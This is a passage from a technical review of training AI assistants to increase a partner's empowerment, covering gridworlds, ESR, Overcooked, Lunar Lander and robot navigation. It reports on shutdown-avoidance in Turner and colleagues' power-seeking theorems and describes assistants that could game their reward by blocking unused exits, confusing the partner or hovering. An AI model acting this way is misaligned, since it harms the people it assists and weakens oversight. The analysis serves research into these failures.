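With a horizon of one to three steps, the end of the corridor looks like a trap because the partner can't get far from it. With a horizon of six steps or more, the partner can get back to most of the room, so being at the apple barely reduces its options. Blocking the corridor then only reduces the number of cells the partner can reach. The discount factor matters because the partner needs a few steps to enter the corridor. At 0.1, the assistant gives those later steps so little weight that it has hardly any reason to block the entrance.

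Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that the designer can prevent this failure by making the horizon and discount factor large enough. That works here because the partner can walk out again. If a one-way gate closed behind the partner, it could never reach more than three cells from the corridor, and the assistant would favour blocking it at every horizon in the table. The assistant would likewise favour blocking a partner who wanted to go home and lock the door for the night.

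Assistance via Empowerment had problems in the same grids. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' tests, it opened the door only with a horizon of 3 steps. In the dead-end grid, it left the corridor clear with a horizon of 1 but blocked it at 3 and 12, so none of these horizons worked in both grids. They suspect that the proxy mixes the assistant's own options with the partner's. Conditioning on the assistant's actions is meant to prevent this. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers two tiny grids and one implementation by the developers of a competing method.

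### Foraging and tag

Estimating where a partner could be many steps from now takes a lot of computation in larger worlds. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore used immediate choice in their other two environments, and left out Assistance via Empowerment because it needs a simulator.

In the foraging game, two agents can pick an apple only if they stand next to it at the same time. The partner learned to forage with a cooperative teammate, and a new assistant then replaced that teammate. It isn't obvious why rewarding the assistant for the partner's immediate choice would teach it to forage. One possible reason is that a partner waiting beside an apple keeps repeating the same action, and becomes less predictable once the apple is gone.

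In the tag game, opponents that have learned to catch the partner chase it through a continuous space while the assistants try to protect it. The score is the number of times the opponents catch the partner. The connection with choice is clearer here, since good protection lets the partner go almost anywhere, rather than in the one sensible direction it has when opponents are close behind.

Franzmeyer and colleagues report that, across the three environments, their assistants did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. An assistant can do better without the task reward because that reward may be hard to learn from. For example, an assistant in the tag game that learns only from catches may not discover which earlier moves would have prevented one. A reward based on its partner's immediate choice gives it feedback at every step.

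These results show that the method isn't limited to opening doors, but they don't show that the assistants would help every partner. The partners in both games had fixed policies that did well when the assistant cooperated or protected them. A human partner might change strategy or want to be caught so that the game ends.

### Do most goals benefit from more options?

Both methods rely on the argument that being able to reach many states helps with most final goals. Franzmeyer and colleagues didn't prove this, but *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains related theorems. That paper is about the danger that, for most reward functions, an optimal agent has reason to keep its options open, which often includes avoiding being switched off. The theorems apply to any optimal agent, so they are also relevant to what a partner could gain from more options.

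Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as its average ability to achieve goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected discounted reward an agent can collect from state $s$ under $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for being in $s$ now, since the agent can't control it, and the fraction keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its current state has a power of 1/2. If an agent can choose between two states to stay in permanently, its power approaches 2/3 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and with three states it approaches 3/4.

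According to one of the theorems, if swapping the names of some states turns every potentially best option at state $s'$ into an option at state $s$, then $s$ has at least as much power as $s'$ for most distributions over reward functions.

In the theorem, "most" means that if we take any distribution and shuffle which states get which rewards in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour $s$ as favour $s'$.

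Suppose an assistant can open one of two doors. Door A leads to one room, door B leads to two, and the partner wants to reach the room it likes best. There are six ways to rank three rooms, and in four of them the favourite is behind door B. If all six rankings are equally likely, opening door B is right two-thirds of the time.

But if the room behind A is a bathroom and the rooms behind B are broom cupboards, most people will want door A. The theorem still holds because it gives equal weight to rankings that put a cupboard first and rankings that put the bathroom first. Turner and colleagues say that some shuffled versions may be more likely than others in practice. Ji and colleagues' guarantee for empowered agents has a similar limit, since it assumes that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution.

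The claim that most goals benefit from more options therefore counts every state equally as a possible goal. It doesn't show that most people benefit, or that a particular person usually does. An assistant that knows nothing about its partner may have no better assumption. But even weak evidence about what people want from a room could be more useful than a count of rooms, which is a good reason to take Du and colleagues' hybrid seriously.

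The symmetry condition also limits the result. Rooms that differ only in name satisfy it, but if one door sometimes sticks, the options on either side may not match exactly. Turner and colleagues prove a less demanding version for agents that maximize only their long-run average reward, but it does not account for how long the agent takes to reach its destination.

Keeping more options open can require a detour, which is a drawback for a partner who does care about time. Turner and colleagues describe a small world in which moving north keeps three final states available and moving northeast keeps only two of those three. With independent random rewards, moving north gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but moving northeast is the best first move for two-thirds of the reward functions because it reaches its two states more directly. An assistant that always steered its partner north would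 give the partner more power on average but slow it down most of the time.

The theorem doesn't automatically apply to empowerment either, because power and empowerment can differ. Suppose a partner visits one of two cafés and then one of two parks. In one town, each café leads to a different park, while in another, both cafés lead to both parks. In either town, the partner can reach two cafés after one step and two parks after two steps, so the usual empowerment measure is the same. But a partner who likes a particular café and a particular park is certain to get both only in the second town. Turner and colleagues give an equivalent example and note that measuring whole trajectories could fix the problem.

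Even power can be misleading when the partner doesn't know how to use its options. Turner and colleagues point out that someone choosing a lottery ticket could, in principle, choose the winning one, but it would be odd to say that they have the power to win. In their formal example, an agent can go left, where it knows how to reach two outcomes, or right, where two of the three outcomes require actions it will almost certainly never find. If the outcomes have independent random rewards between 0 and 1, and the agent only cares where it ends up, it can expect 2/3 on the left. On the right it could expect 3/4 if it knew every action, but with what it knows, it can expect only 1/2. An assistant that counted every reachable outcome would send the agent right, even though it would do better on the left.

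## How can partner empowerment be learned without a simulator?

An assistant can learn to estimate its partner's empowerment from a record of what the partner did and what happened afterwards. This requires neither the rules of the world, which the planning companions needed, nor a simulator for running random action sequences, which Du and colleagues' assistant used. Vivek Myers, Evan Ellis and colleagues introduced the main method for this, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). Successor representations are learned summaries of which states tend to follow from a given situation. The assistant still has to practise with its partner, and in the published experiments both were programs in a simulated world.

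### Effective empowerment

A record of what the partner did is a poor guide to what it could do at its best. ESR therefore drops the maximum from the original definition of empowerment and measures *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the partner's current action and a later state under the policies both agents actually follow.

The later state lies a random number of steps ahead. The program draws this number, $K$, from a geometric distribution:

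$$P(K = k) = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{k-1}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, $K$ averages 10. It equals 1 with probability 0.1 and exceeds 20 with probability of about 0.12. Near consequences count most, but later ones still count because there is no fixed horizon.

The assistant tries to maximise the total over the whole interaction:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

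Here $a^H_t$ is the partner's action at step $t$, $s^+$ is the state $K$ steps later, and $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the partner and the assistant. Because the formula sums over all steps, the assistant can gain by acting now to give the partner more influence later. In one test by Myers and colleagues, an assistant trained to consider only its immediate reward did far worse than the usual version.

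### Learning a ratio by matching

For a single action and a single later state, the information is the logarithm of a ratio:

$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}$$

Suppose the partner is in a hallway and turns left or right equally often. After a left turn, it ends up in the kitchen 80% of the time and the garden 20% of the time. After a right turn, the percentages are reversed. When a left turn leads to the kitchen, the ratio is 0.8 to 0.5, which gives 0.68 bits. When it leads to the garden, the ratio is 0.2 to 0.5, which gives −1.32 bits. The mutual information is the average weighted by how often each case occurs, which is 0.28 bits. If the assistant locks the kitchen, both turns lead to the garden, the ratio is always 1, and the mutual information falls to zero.

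These probabilities are hard to estimate directly when the state is an image, because there are far too many possible images. ESR instead trains neural networks to produce three representations, each a list of numbers:

- $\phi(s, a^R, a^H)$ describes the current state, the assistant's action $a^R$ and the partner's action.
- $\phi'(s, a^R)$ leaves out the partner's action.
- $\psi(s^+)$ describes a later state.

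The networks learn by playing a matching game. The program takes $N$ moments from the record, each with a later state from the same episode, and mixes up the later states. For each moment, the networks have to work out which later state belongs to it. They score a possible match by its inner product, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training maximises

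$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \log \frac{e^{x_i \cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_i \cdot y_j}} + \log \frac{e^{x_i \cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j \cdot y_i}} \right]$$

where $x_i$ is the representation of moment $i$ and $y_j$ is the representation of later state $j$. The first term rewards the networks for finding the right later state for a moment, and the second for finding the right moment for a later state. This is a contrastive loss, so called because the networks learn by contrasting true pairs with false ones. The program applies it twice, once with $\phi$ and once with $\phi'$, and uses the same $\psi$ both times.

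The second term matters because, with the first term alone, the networks could add any amount to all the scores for one moment without changing their guesses. That amount could differ from moment to moment, and it would end up in the assistant's reward. With matching in both directions, the networks can only add the same constant to every score in the table without changing their guesses.

If training works perfectly, the two inner products become

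$$\phi \cdot \psi = \log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{C_1\, P(s^+)} \qquad \phi' \cdot \psi = \log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)}{C_2\, P(s^+)}$$

where $P(s^+)$ is how common the later state is in the record as a whole, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Subtracting the second from the first cancels $P(s^+)$ and leaves the ratio that effective empowerment needs, plus a constant. In the hallway example, suppose that the kitchen makes up 10% of all later states. Ignoring the constants, the first inner product is $\log_2(0.8/0.1)$, or 3 bits, and the second is $\log_2(0.5/0.1)$, or 2.32 bits. The difference is 0.68 bits, the same as before.

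### The training loop

The assistant's reward is this difference:

$$r = \left(\phi(s, a^R, a^H) - \phi'(s, a^R)\right) \cdot \psi(s^+)$$

Training repeats four steps:

1. The partner and the assistant act together, and the program stores what happened.
2. The program updates the three representations with the contrastive loss.
3. It samples later states from the stored episodes and calculates the reward.
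4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, uses this reward to improve the assistant's policy.

The leftover constant adds the same amount to the reward at every step, which does not change the best policy if every episode has the same length. But if an episode ended as soon as the partner reached its goal, a positive constant would give the assistant a reason to delay the partner.

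Each reward is also noisy because it depends on which later state the program draws. In the hallway, a left turn earns either 0.68 or −1.32 bits. Myers and colleagues derived a formula that averages over the later states, but it requires the representations to follow a bell curve and worked less well in practice.

In theory, the networks don't need the assistant's action as an input. Including it helped considerably, most of all in the harder tasks, probably because the networks can then account for the assistant's effects instead of treating them as noise.

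### Up to ten blocks on a grid

Myers and colleagues first tested ESR on a version of Du and colleagues' grid of movable blocks. They used 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks and averaged the results over 20 training runs. They compared ESR with the variance proxy, Du and colleagues' goal inference, and reward inference, a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

With two blocks, ESR and the variance proxy ended up performing about equally well, though ESR took longer to learn. With more blocks, ESR did much better than all the others, and the variance proxy did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The proxy may have done badly because random action sequences rarely get far on a crowded grid, so moving one block hardly changes the variance of where they end. Goal inference also failed on the harder grids, even though, unlike ESR, it had access to a model of the world.

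These results support the claim that ESR copes better with complicated surroundings. But crowded grids suit empowerment, as Du and colleagues' original scenarios did.

### Helping in a simulated kitchen

The second test used the cooking game Overcooked. The assistant saw the kitchen as an image, and its partner was a policy trained to imitate recorded human play. No people took part. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

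| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Variance proxy | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |
| Coordination ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |

ESR beat the random assistant by 32%, 40% and 21% without receiving the game's reward. The gains look real given ESR's reported margins of error (4.08, 0.69 and 5.37), but the coordination ring result comes from only five training runs.

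The other baselines are weak. Reward inference beat the random assistant in only one kitchen, by less than a point. The variance proxy did worse than the random assistant in every kitchen. In one, it scored 5 against the random assistant's 69, which suggests that it was getting in the partner's way. The random assistant's score suggests that the partner can do much of the cooking alone. The comparison doesn't include an assistant that stands still or one trained directly on the score, so it shows that ESR helps, but not how close it comes to the most an assistant could help.

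In the coordination ring, the ESR assistant learned to wait until its partner had put an onion in a pot, and then added one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues explain that following the partner's lead gives the partner's actions more impact. Filling the other pot might have produced a soup sooner, so the example shows how empowering a partner differs from finishing its task.

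ESR trains an assistant with one particular partner, and these experiments don't test how well it adapts to another. The same kitchens may not be a good test of that. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) traced most failures with unfamiliar partners in the original game to states that the agents had not seen in training. Adding such states to the training removed much of the problem. If an ESR assistant did well with a new partner in these kitchens, it might be because it had seen enough of the possible states in training, not because it had adapted to the partner.

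### From empowerment to reward

ESR gives the assistant no information about what the partner wants, so Myers and colleagues also tried to prove that a partner with more effective empowerment gets more of it. They describe their theorem as the first formal link between the two, to the best of their knowledge. Rearranged, it says

$$\mathcal{J} \ge \frac{e}{\beta} \sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

where $\mathcal{J}$ is the partner's expected reward, averaged over the goals it might have and measured on a scale from 0 to 1. $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment in nats, and $e$ is about 2.72. The number $\beta$ says how consistently the partner chooses well. The partner takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the total reward it can expect after that action. A partner with $\beta = 0$ acts at random, and one with a very large $\beta$ almost always takes the best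 action.

The guarantee gets weaker as the partner gets more rational. The table shows this for a fixed effective empowerment of 0.25 nats.

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing an option worth 0.6 over one worth 0.5 | Guaranteed average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 | 57% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.14 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.03 |

Effective empowerment may rise with $\beta$, because a more consistent partner's actions depend more on its goal. But in the proof, the total is information about one future state, so it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of states. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing for a nearly perfect partner, though such a partner may still do well.

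### Are the theorem's assumptions realistic?

The theorem assumes that the partner's possible goals are spread evenly over the states, so that no state is more likely to matter than any other. The same assumption made a broom cupboard as valuable as a bathroom in the earlier example. It also means that the designer's choice of states affects what the average partner is supposed to want. If the designer divides a lamp's brightness into a hundred settings, the partner is assumed to be a hundred times as likely to have a favourite among them. Myers and colleagues say that their argument can work for other distributions of goals if it is corrected to favour the states that people are more likely to value.

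A second assumption is that the partner can eventually reach every state from wherever it starts. This rules out anything irreversible, such as breaking an object or going through a one-way door. An assistant's worst mistakes are likely to be irreversible, so the theorem doesn't cover the cases where a guarantee would be most useful.

The theorem also holds only for a sufficiently long horizon, meaning $\gamma$ close to 1, and gives no threshold. The standard policy in the grid used 0.9. The proof relies on the direct effect of any single action fading over a long horizon, as it does in a world where the partner can always go back. A partner that turns left in the hallway has plenty of time to visit the garden later. In the limit, the theorem therefore measures how much the partner's actions reveal about its goal rather than how much they change, because an action carries information about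 the distant future only through the goal, which affects where the partner will spend its time.

The long horizon also conflicts with the model of the partner. If total reward runs from 0 to 1, a wrong move that wastes one step lowers the total by at most $1-\gamma$, or 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A partner with $\beta = 10$ would then choose the right move over the wrong one only 52% of the time. If $\gamma$ moves closer to 1 and $\beta$ stays the same, the partner behaves more and more as if it had no goal. A larger $\beta$ would fix this but weaken the guarantee.

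The partner must also value each action correctly, given what the assistant is going to do. Someone who has used a machine for years may come close to this, but a new user won't. Noisy rationality may also be a poor description of people. *AssistanceZero* (2025) used eight different models of a human builder to train assistants to help build a structure that only the builder had in mind, then tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with reward-maximising models did worst, and the paper concludes that treating people as rational or noisily rational is a problem. The ESR kitchens avoid this problem by using a partner that imitates people.

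One step in the published proof also looks wrong. A lemma shows that when a partner's options have values between 0 and 1, its choice can be at most $(\beta/e)^2$ nats less uncertain than a random one. The proof then multiplies this limit by the square of the partner's average advantage over acting at random, which the lemma doesn't justify. For example, a partner with $\beta = 1$ and two options worth 1 and 0 chooses the better one 73% of the time, so its choice is 0.11 nats less uncertain than a coin toss. The proof's smaller limit would allow only 0.007. The theorem might still be true, but for now it is better to treat it as a motivation for ESR than as a guarantee.

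Ji and colleagues, three of whom also worked on ESR, later proved the different bound described above. It has no $\beta$, so it doesn't weaken as the agent becomes more rational.

### What happens when the partner is predictable?

Suppose that a left turn in the hallway now always leads to the kitchen, a right turn always leads to the garden, and the partner turns left 90% of the time. An observer would already expect the partner to end up in the kitchen, so the result of a left turn diverges from the average outcome by only 0.15 bits. The result of a right turn is more surprising and diverges by 3.32 bits. Mutual information is the average of these divergences, weighted by how often the partner takes each turn. Here it is 0.47 bits.

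*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* states instead that mutual information equals the largest divergence, which would be 3.32 bits here. That is true only when the partner's action probabilities achieve the channel capacity. In the hallway this happens when the partner takes each turn half the time, and both divergences are then 1 bit. The error doesn't affect the experiments, because the algorithm estimates the average divergence. The paper also describes the assistant as enlarging the whole set of futures its partner can choose from, which describes the original, potential form of empowerment better than it describes what ESR rewards.

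An advantage of using the average is that the assistant has no reason to hand over the lamp with a hundred settings to a partner who never touches it, because that partner gets no effective empowerment from it. Myers and colleagues make the same point when they say their objective empowers people to reach the states they want instead of all states.

The disadvantage is that options the partner never uses have no value, even when they matter. If the partner always turns left, its effective empowerment in the hallway is zero, so the assistant can block the way to the garden without losing reward. The same goes for a fire exit that the partner has never needed. An assistant that maximised potential empowerment would keep the exit clear.

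The assistant could also increase its reward by making the partner less decisive. If removing a signpost led the partner to turn left only half the time, effective empowerment would rise from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, even though the partner could do no more than before. Immediate choice has the same weakness. No such behaviour was reported in the ESR experiments, but they gave the assistant no obvious way to confuse its partner.

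Predictability is a serious problem because competent people tend to be predictable once we know what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that if a partner always acts the same way for a given goal, its actions give an observer who knows the goal no information about what follows. Any information they do provide comes from the observer's uncertainty about the goal. If the partner is equally likely to want any of four things, its actions can provide at most 2 bits in total, however many options it has. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider this the typical case, since pursuing a goal rationally leaves little to chance, whereas maximising information requires acting at random.

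A hidden goal can also make an action look influential when it has no effect. For example, a partner might always say "kitchen" or "garden" aloud before going there, with nobody listening. The word predicts where the partner will be later, and ESR learns only from what the partner chose to do, so its networks would give the word the same score as a button that opened the right door. Defining the channel by intervention, as Salge and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

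A later method for language models deliberately uses predictability. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) points out that effective empowerment can't exceed the entropy of what a person writes next. Writing easily predicted text gives the person little influence, so the assistant learns to write that text itself.

### Practical limits and later work

ESR requires a record of the partner's actions. A game controller provides one, but video of someone walking around a kitchen doesn't, and the designer would have to decide where one action ends and the next begins. Myers and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

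They also assume that the partner and the assistant share the same state. If the assistant could control what it observes, it might increase its reward without helping the partner, by looking away from places where the partner has no influence.

The assistant has to learn by trial and error alongside its partner, which would be slow and possibly unpleasant for a person. Each run took 5 to 10 hours of computing even in these small worlds. Learning from old recordings would avoid much of this. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates a single agent's own empowerment that way, and agents that received the estimate as a bonus learned faster in several simulated mazes and object-moving tasks. The choice of estimator matters a lot. Of the four other estimators in the paper, one gave reasonable but noisy values that caught only the coarse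 trends, and another gave virtually unbounded values. Nobody has yet shown that the new estimator works for an assistant and a partner.

No one appears to have independently replicated ESR. In the closest work, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues also trained assistants to maximise a simulated user's effective empowerment, in order to study the effect on bystanders. They used five-by-five grids, looked three steps ahead and estimated empowerment by sampling possible futures in a simulator. Their results are therefore evidence about the reward, but not about whether contrastive learning estimates it well.

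## Does it help people who operate a machine or walk near a robot?

Rewards based on human empowerment have helped people in a few small studies with simulated machines. Players landed a simulated spacecraft about twice as often when their assistant's training included an empowerment bonus. People also rated a simulated robot as more social when it had learned to preserve the empowerment of those around it. However, both the assistant and the robot also learned from an ordinary task reward.

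### Landing a simulated spacecraft

Du and colleagues believed their 2020 study was the first to successfully use empowerment to assist real people. Participants played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An attempt fails if the craft crashes, flies off the screen or runs out of time.

The player shared control with an assistant. The assistant received the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. At each step, it estimated how much reward each of the six possible actions would lead to. It overrode the player only when the player's action scored worse than the best action by more than a set margin. A larger margin left the player with more control.

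Du and colleagues compared two versions of the assistant. Both earned reward for landing at the flags, and one also received an empowerment bonus with a weight of 0.001. The bonus was the variance proxy described earlier, computed from the craft's final positions after each of ten random action sequences. The study therefore tests whether the bonus improves an assistant that already learns from successful landings.

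Each version first practised for 500 games with a simulated player. Then 20 people, aged 21 to 49, played 25 games to learn the controls and 50 games with each version, which kept learning during those games. The order of the two versions varied, and participants didn't know how the versions differed.

The average success rate was 17% without the bonus (standard deviation 9) and 33% with it (standard deviation 7), or about eight more landings in 50 games (paired t-test, p < 0.0001). The difference is about two standard deviations, which is a very large effect. But the paper gives no crash rate, so we can't tell how much crashes fell, or whether some became timeouts instead of landings. Also, no participants played the 50 games alone, so the study doesn't show how much either assistant helped compared with none.

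### Why the assistant steadied the craft

Participants said that the assistant with the bonus slowed and steadied the craft, which made it easier to steer towards the flags. No rule required this behaviour. It probably emerged because random actions move a slow, upright craft to more varied positions than a fast-falling one, which will hit the ground in nearly the same place whatever the engines do.

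A craft that has landed can't go anywhere, so the bonus alone gives the assistant a reason not to land. When Du and colleagues weighted the bonus too heavily, the assistant overrode the player and hovered. This also shows that the bonus measures how controllable the craft is, whoever is controlling it, rather than how much control the player has. That is because the simulated sequences use random actions for the craft.

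Tests with simulated players show the same problem. The table gives each player's success rate alone and with the best assistant of each kind, averaged over ten training runs.

| Simulated player | Alone | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Often repeats its last action | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
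| Steers sideways but never fires the main engine | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The bonus raised the success rates of three of the four players, including one that did nothing. That player had no influence over the craft, so a higher success rate is not by itself evidence that an assistant has empowered anyone.

### Walking past a robot

A robot crossing a crowded room has its own destination, and the people around it have theirs. Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot with the reward

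$$R = 0.25\, R_{\text{task}} + 0.75\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{people}}$$

The task part pays 1 when the robot reaches its target, takes away 0.25 for a collision, and deducts up to about 0.1 for coming within 0.2 metres of someone. The other part is the estimated empowerment of the people nearby. Unlike the reward for landing at the flags, nothing in this formula refers to where the people want to go. (The published update rule adds the two parts without these weights, so the balance used in training is uncertain.)

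To estimate empowerment, the program makes a small map of the positions and velocities of each person's neighbours. It uses the variational method to estimate how much the person's choice of velocity could affect this map one step later. If the robot blocks someone's way, fewer of their choices have distinct results. The map leaves out walls and furniture, and van der Heiden and colleagues suggest adding fixed objects in future.

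The researchers tested the robot in 500 simulated scenes with five pedestrians, who followed a standard collision-avoidance rule. They mainly compared it with SARL, an earlier robot trained on a similar task reward without the empowerment term. The table also includes a robot that the pedestrians couldn't see, so it had to do all the avoiding.

| Robot | Robot's travel time | People's travel time | Average distance to people | Jerk |
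|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible to people | 11.5 | 9.1 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| SARL | 10.6 | 10.7 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| With empowerment | 10.9 | 9.1 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

The robot with the empowerment term took 0.3 seconds longer than SARL but saved each person 1.6 seconds on average. People reached their targets as quickly as when they couldn't see the robot and so didn't react to it. The robot also moved more smoothly, as measured by jerk (how quickly acceleration changes). The benefit seems to have come from when and where the robot moved, since it didn't keep much further from people than SARL did. In one scene it waited for three people to pass, while SARL overtook two of them and made the third change course.

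Thirty people then each controlled a pedestrian in a simulator, crossed paths with a robot at a right angle and rated its social behaviour from 1 to 10. The robot with the empowerment term received the highest scores, and scores differed significantly among the three robots (analysis of variance, F(2, 27) = 13.485, p < 0.01). However, van der Heiden and colleagues show the scores only as box plots and don't test which pairs of robots differ.

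The paper describes the test as a repeated-measures analysis, which means that each person rated every robot. With 30 people and three robots, the second number in brackets should then be 58. The published 27 would fit three groups of ten people, with each person rating only one robot. In that case, the choice of robot would account for about half of the variation in scores, which is a large effect but based on only ten ratings per robot.

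### Can empowerment measure how socially a robot moves?

Researchers usually judge how a robot behaves around people by whether it collides with them or enters their personal space. *In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring human empowerment as well. It uses the same kind of map and neural networks, but only to score robots that others have trained. In the paper's simulations, people's empowerment fell as everyone converged on the middle of a circle and recovered as they moved apart. A standard measure of discomfort did not capture this gradual loss of room, because it stayed at zero until people were very close together and then jumped.

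Baddam and colleagues ran 500 trials with each of four navigation methods. Average empowerment differed between methods (p < 10⁻²⁶⁴) on a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares groups without assuming a bell curve. In follow-up tests, two of the methods differed from all the others. The differences are therefore not random noise, but they don't show that the score reflects how people feel about a robot. No people took part, and Baddam and colleagues say user studies should come next.

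The score can also miss obvious failures. A collision ends the trial, so the average leaves out any empowerment the person would have lost afterwards. One robot drove in a straight line and failed in 95% of trials. Baddam and colleagues acknowledge that methods with low success rates can still score well on empowerment, and they recommend using it alongside existing measures, which would count the collisions.

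If nobody is close enough to appear on the map, it stays empty whichever way the person walks, so by the formula someone with plenty of room would have no empowerment. In the simulations, though, estimated empowerment was highest when few people were around. Either the maps were rarely empty or the networks were measuring something other than what the formula defines. Researchers should find out which before they use the score to compare robots.

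### Learning to interpret a person's commands

Some people control machines through signals with no obvious meaning, such as eye movements or muscle activity. An adaptive interface learns to turn these signals into actions. In *ASHA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) trained one for people who used their gaze to make a simulated robot arm flip a switch or reach for a bottle. It learned from feedback on whether each attempt succeeded, so it still needed a task reward. Such feedback is rare, so they made better use of it by working out, after each success, what the best route to that result would have been.

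Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, removed the task reward altogether. Their interface earns reward for the mutual information between the person's command $x_t$ and the change of state that follows:

$$I(x_t;\, (s_t, s_{t+1})) = I(s_t; x_t) + I(x_t;\, s_{t+1} \mid s_t)$$

The second term on the right is effective empowerment over a single step. Reddy and colleagues argue that this term isn't enough by itself, because it stays the same when a keyboard's keys are scrambled, as long as each key still types one letter. They include the first term, which measures how closely commands depend on the situation, because they expect people to give more consistent commands when an interface is intuitive.

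But the two terms can cancel out. Suppose a craft tilts left or right equally often, and two keys push it in different directions.

| Interface | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive: the person always presses the correcting key | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Confusing: the person presses keys at random | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The total equals the overall variety of commands minus the uncertainty that remains about which command was given once both states are known. If each command has a distinct result, no uncertainty remains, and a confused person can score as well as a confident one. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee an intuitive interface.

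It helped in a simple experiment. Twelve people used a mouse to move a cursor to a target while the interface rotated their movements by some angle. In one phase, they used five random angles for ten rounds each. In the other, the interface tried up to 30 angles to find the one with the highest mutual information. People reached the target much faster with the learned angles, and higher mutual information went with better performance (rank correlation 0.87). One possible reason is that bad angles often left people stuck at the edge of the screen, where many commands have no effect.

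The interface usually settled on either no rotation or a half turn, which reverses every movement. Several participants said a half turn was easy to handle, but the result shows that the reward doesn't favour the direction a person intended over its opposite. The interface had only one angle to learn, and it was compared with random angles. In a harder test, it learned eight numbers that turned hand gestures into thrusts in Lunar Lander. The only player was the paper's first author, who after 200 games usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed.

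Calculating the score only one step ahead can also penalise useful help. Reddy and colleagues calculated their score for recordings from earlier studies, including one in which an assistant prevented crashes in Lunar Lander by ignoring many of the player's commands. Over one step, more information correlated with worse results, because the assistant weakened the link between each command and the next state. When they measured the link between commands and the end of the game, the correlation became positive, because a player whose craft stays in the air has more influence later on.

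The rank correlation between the score and task performance averaged 0.43 across the five sets of recordings. This figure is probably too high, because Reddy and colleagues changed the time span for two of the sets after seeing the negative result. They acknowledge that choosing the span requires knowing how soon people want their commands to take effect.

An interface has a narrower role than an assistant that empowers its partner, even over a longer span. It can make a wheelchair follow every command, but it won't open a locked door. The assistants in earlier sections are rewarded for changing what the partner can do next, even if the machine already follows the partner's commands.

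### Did people feel more in control?

Du et al. and Reddy et al. both asked participants about control on a scale from 1 to 7. Van der Heiden et al. asked people to rate the robot, not their own freedom to move.

| Statement | Comparison version | Empowerment or information version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander: "I had sufficient control" | 3.60 | 4.70 | 0.025 (0.175 corrected) |
| Lander: the assistant often overrode useful inputs | 5.35 | 4.50 | 0.053 (0.371 corrected) |
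| Lander: the assistant made parts of the task easier | 5.55 | 6.40 | 0.001 (0.007 corrected) |
| Cursor: "I felt in control" | 4.08 | 4.92 | above 0.05 |
| Cursor: the system improved over time | 3.33 | 5.83 | below 0.01 |

The corrected values account for Du and colleagues having tested seven statements, any of which might have shown a difference by chance. After this correction, there is still strong evidence that participants found the game easier, but only weak evidence that they felt more in control. In the cursor study, people also noticed the improvement, but the rise in felt control wasn't significant. With 20 and 12 participants, both studies could easily have missed a real effect, and average felt control rose in both.

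In the lander study, however, some participants said that the craft was steadier but that they had less control over the side thrusters. Most could work with this, and when asked whether they preferred the assistant with the bonus, participants most often answered 7. They may have cared more about landing than about having each command obeyed.

The cursor and gesture experiments are the only ones here in which people used a machine trained without a task reward. The machine was instead rewarded for how well commands were conveyed. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also removed the task reward, from an assistant that empowers its partner over many steps, but tested it only with simulated partners. The lander assistant would probably have been useless without its task reward, because only the reward for landing encouraged it to let the craft touch the ground.

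## Can a language model be trained to empower its user?

Researchers have trained language models to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the rest to the user. In one small study, most people preferred an assistant trained this way to an untrained one. It is less clear whether the training gave users more influence over the program, because the training rule only determines how much the assistant should write.

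### When actions are text

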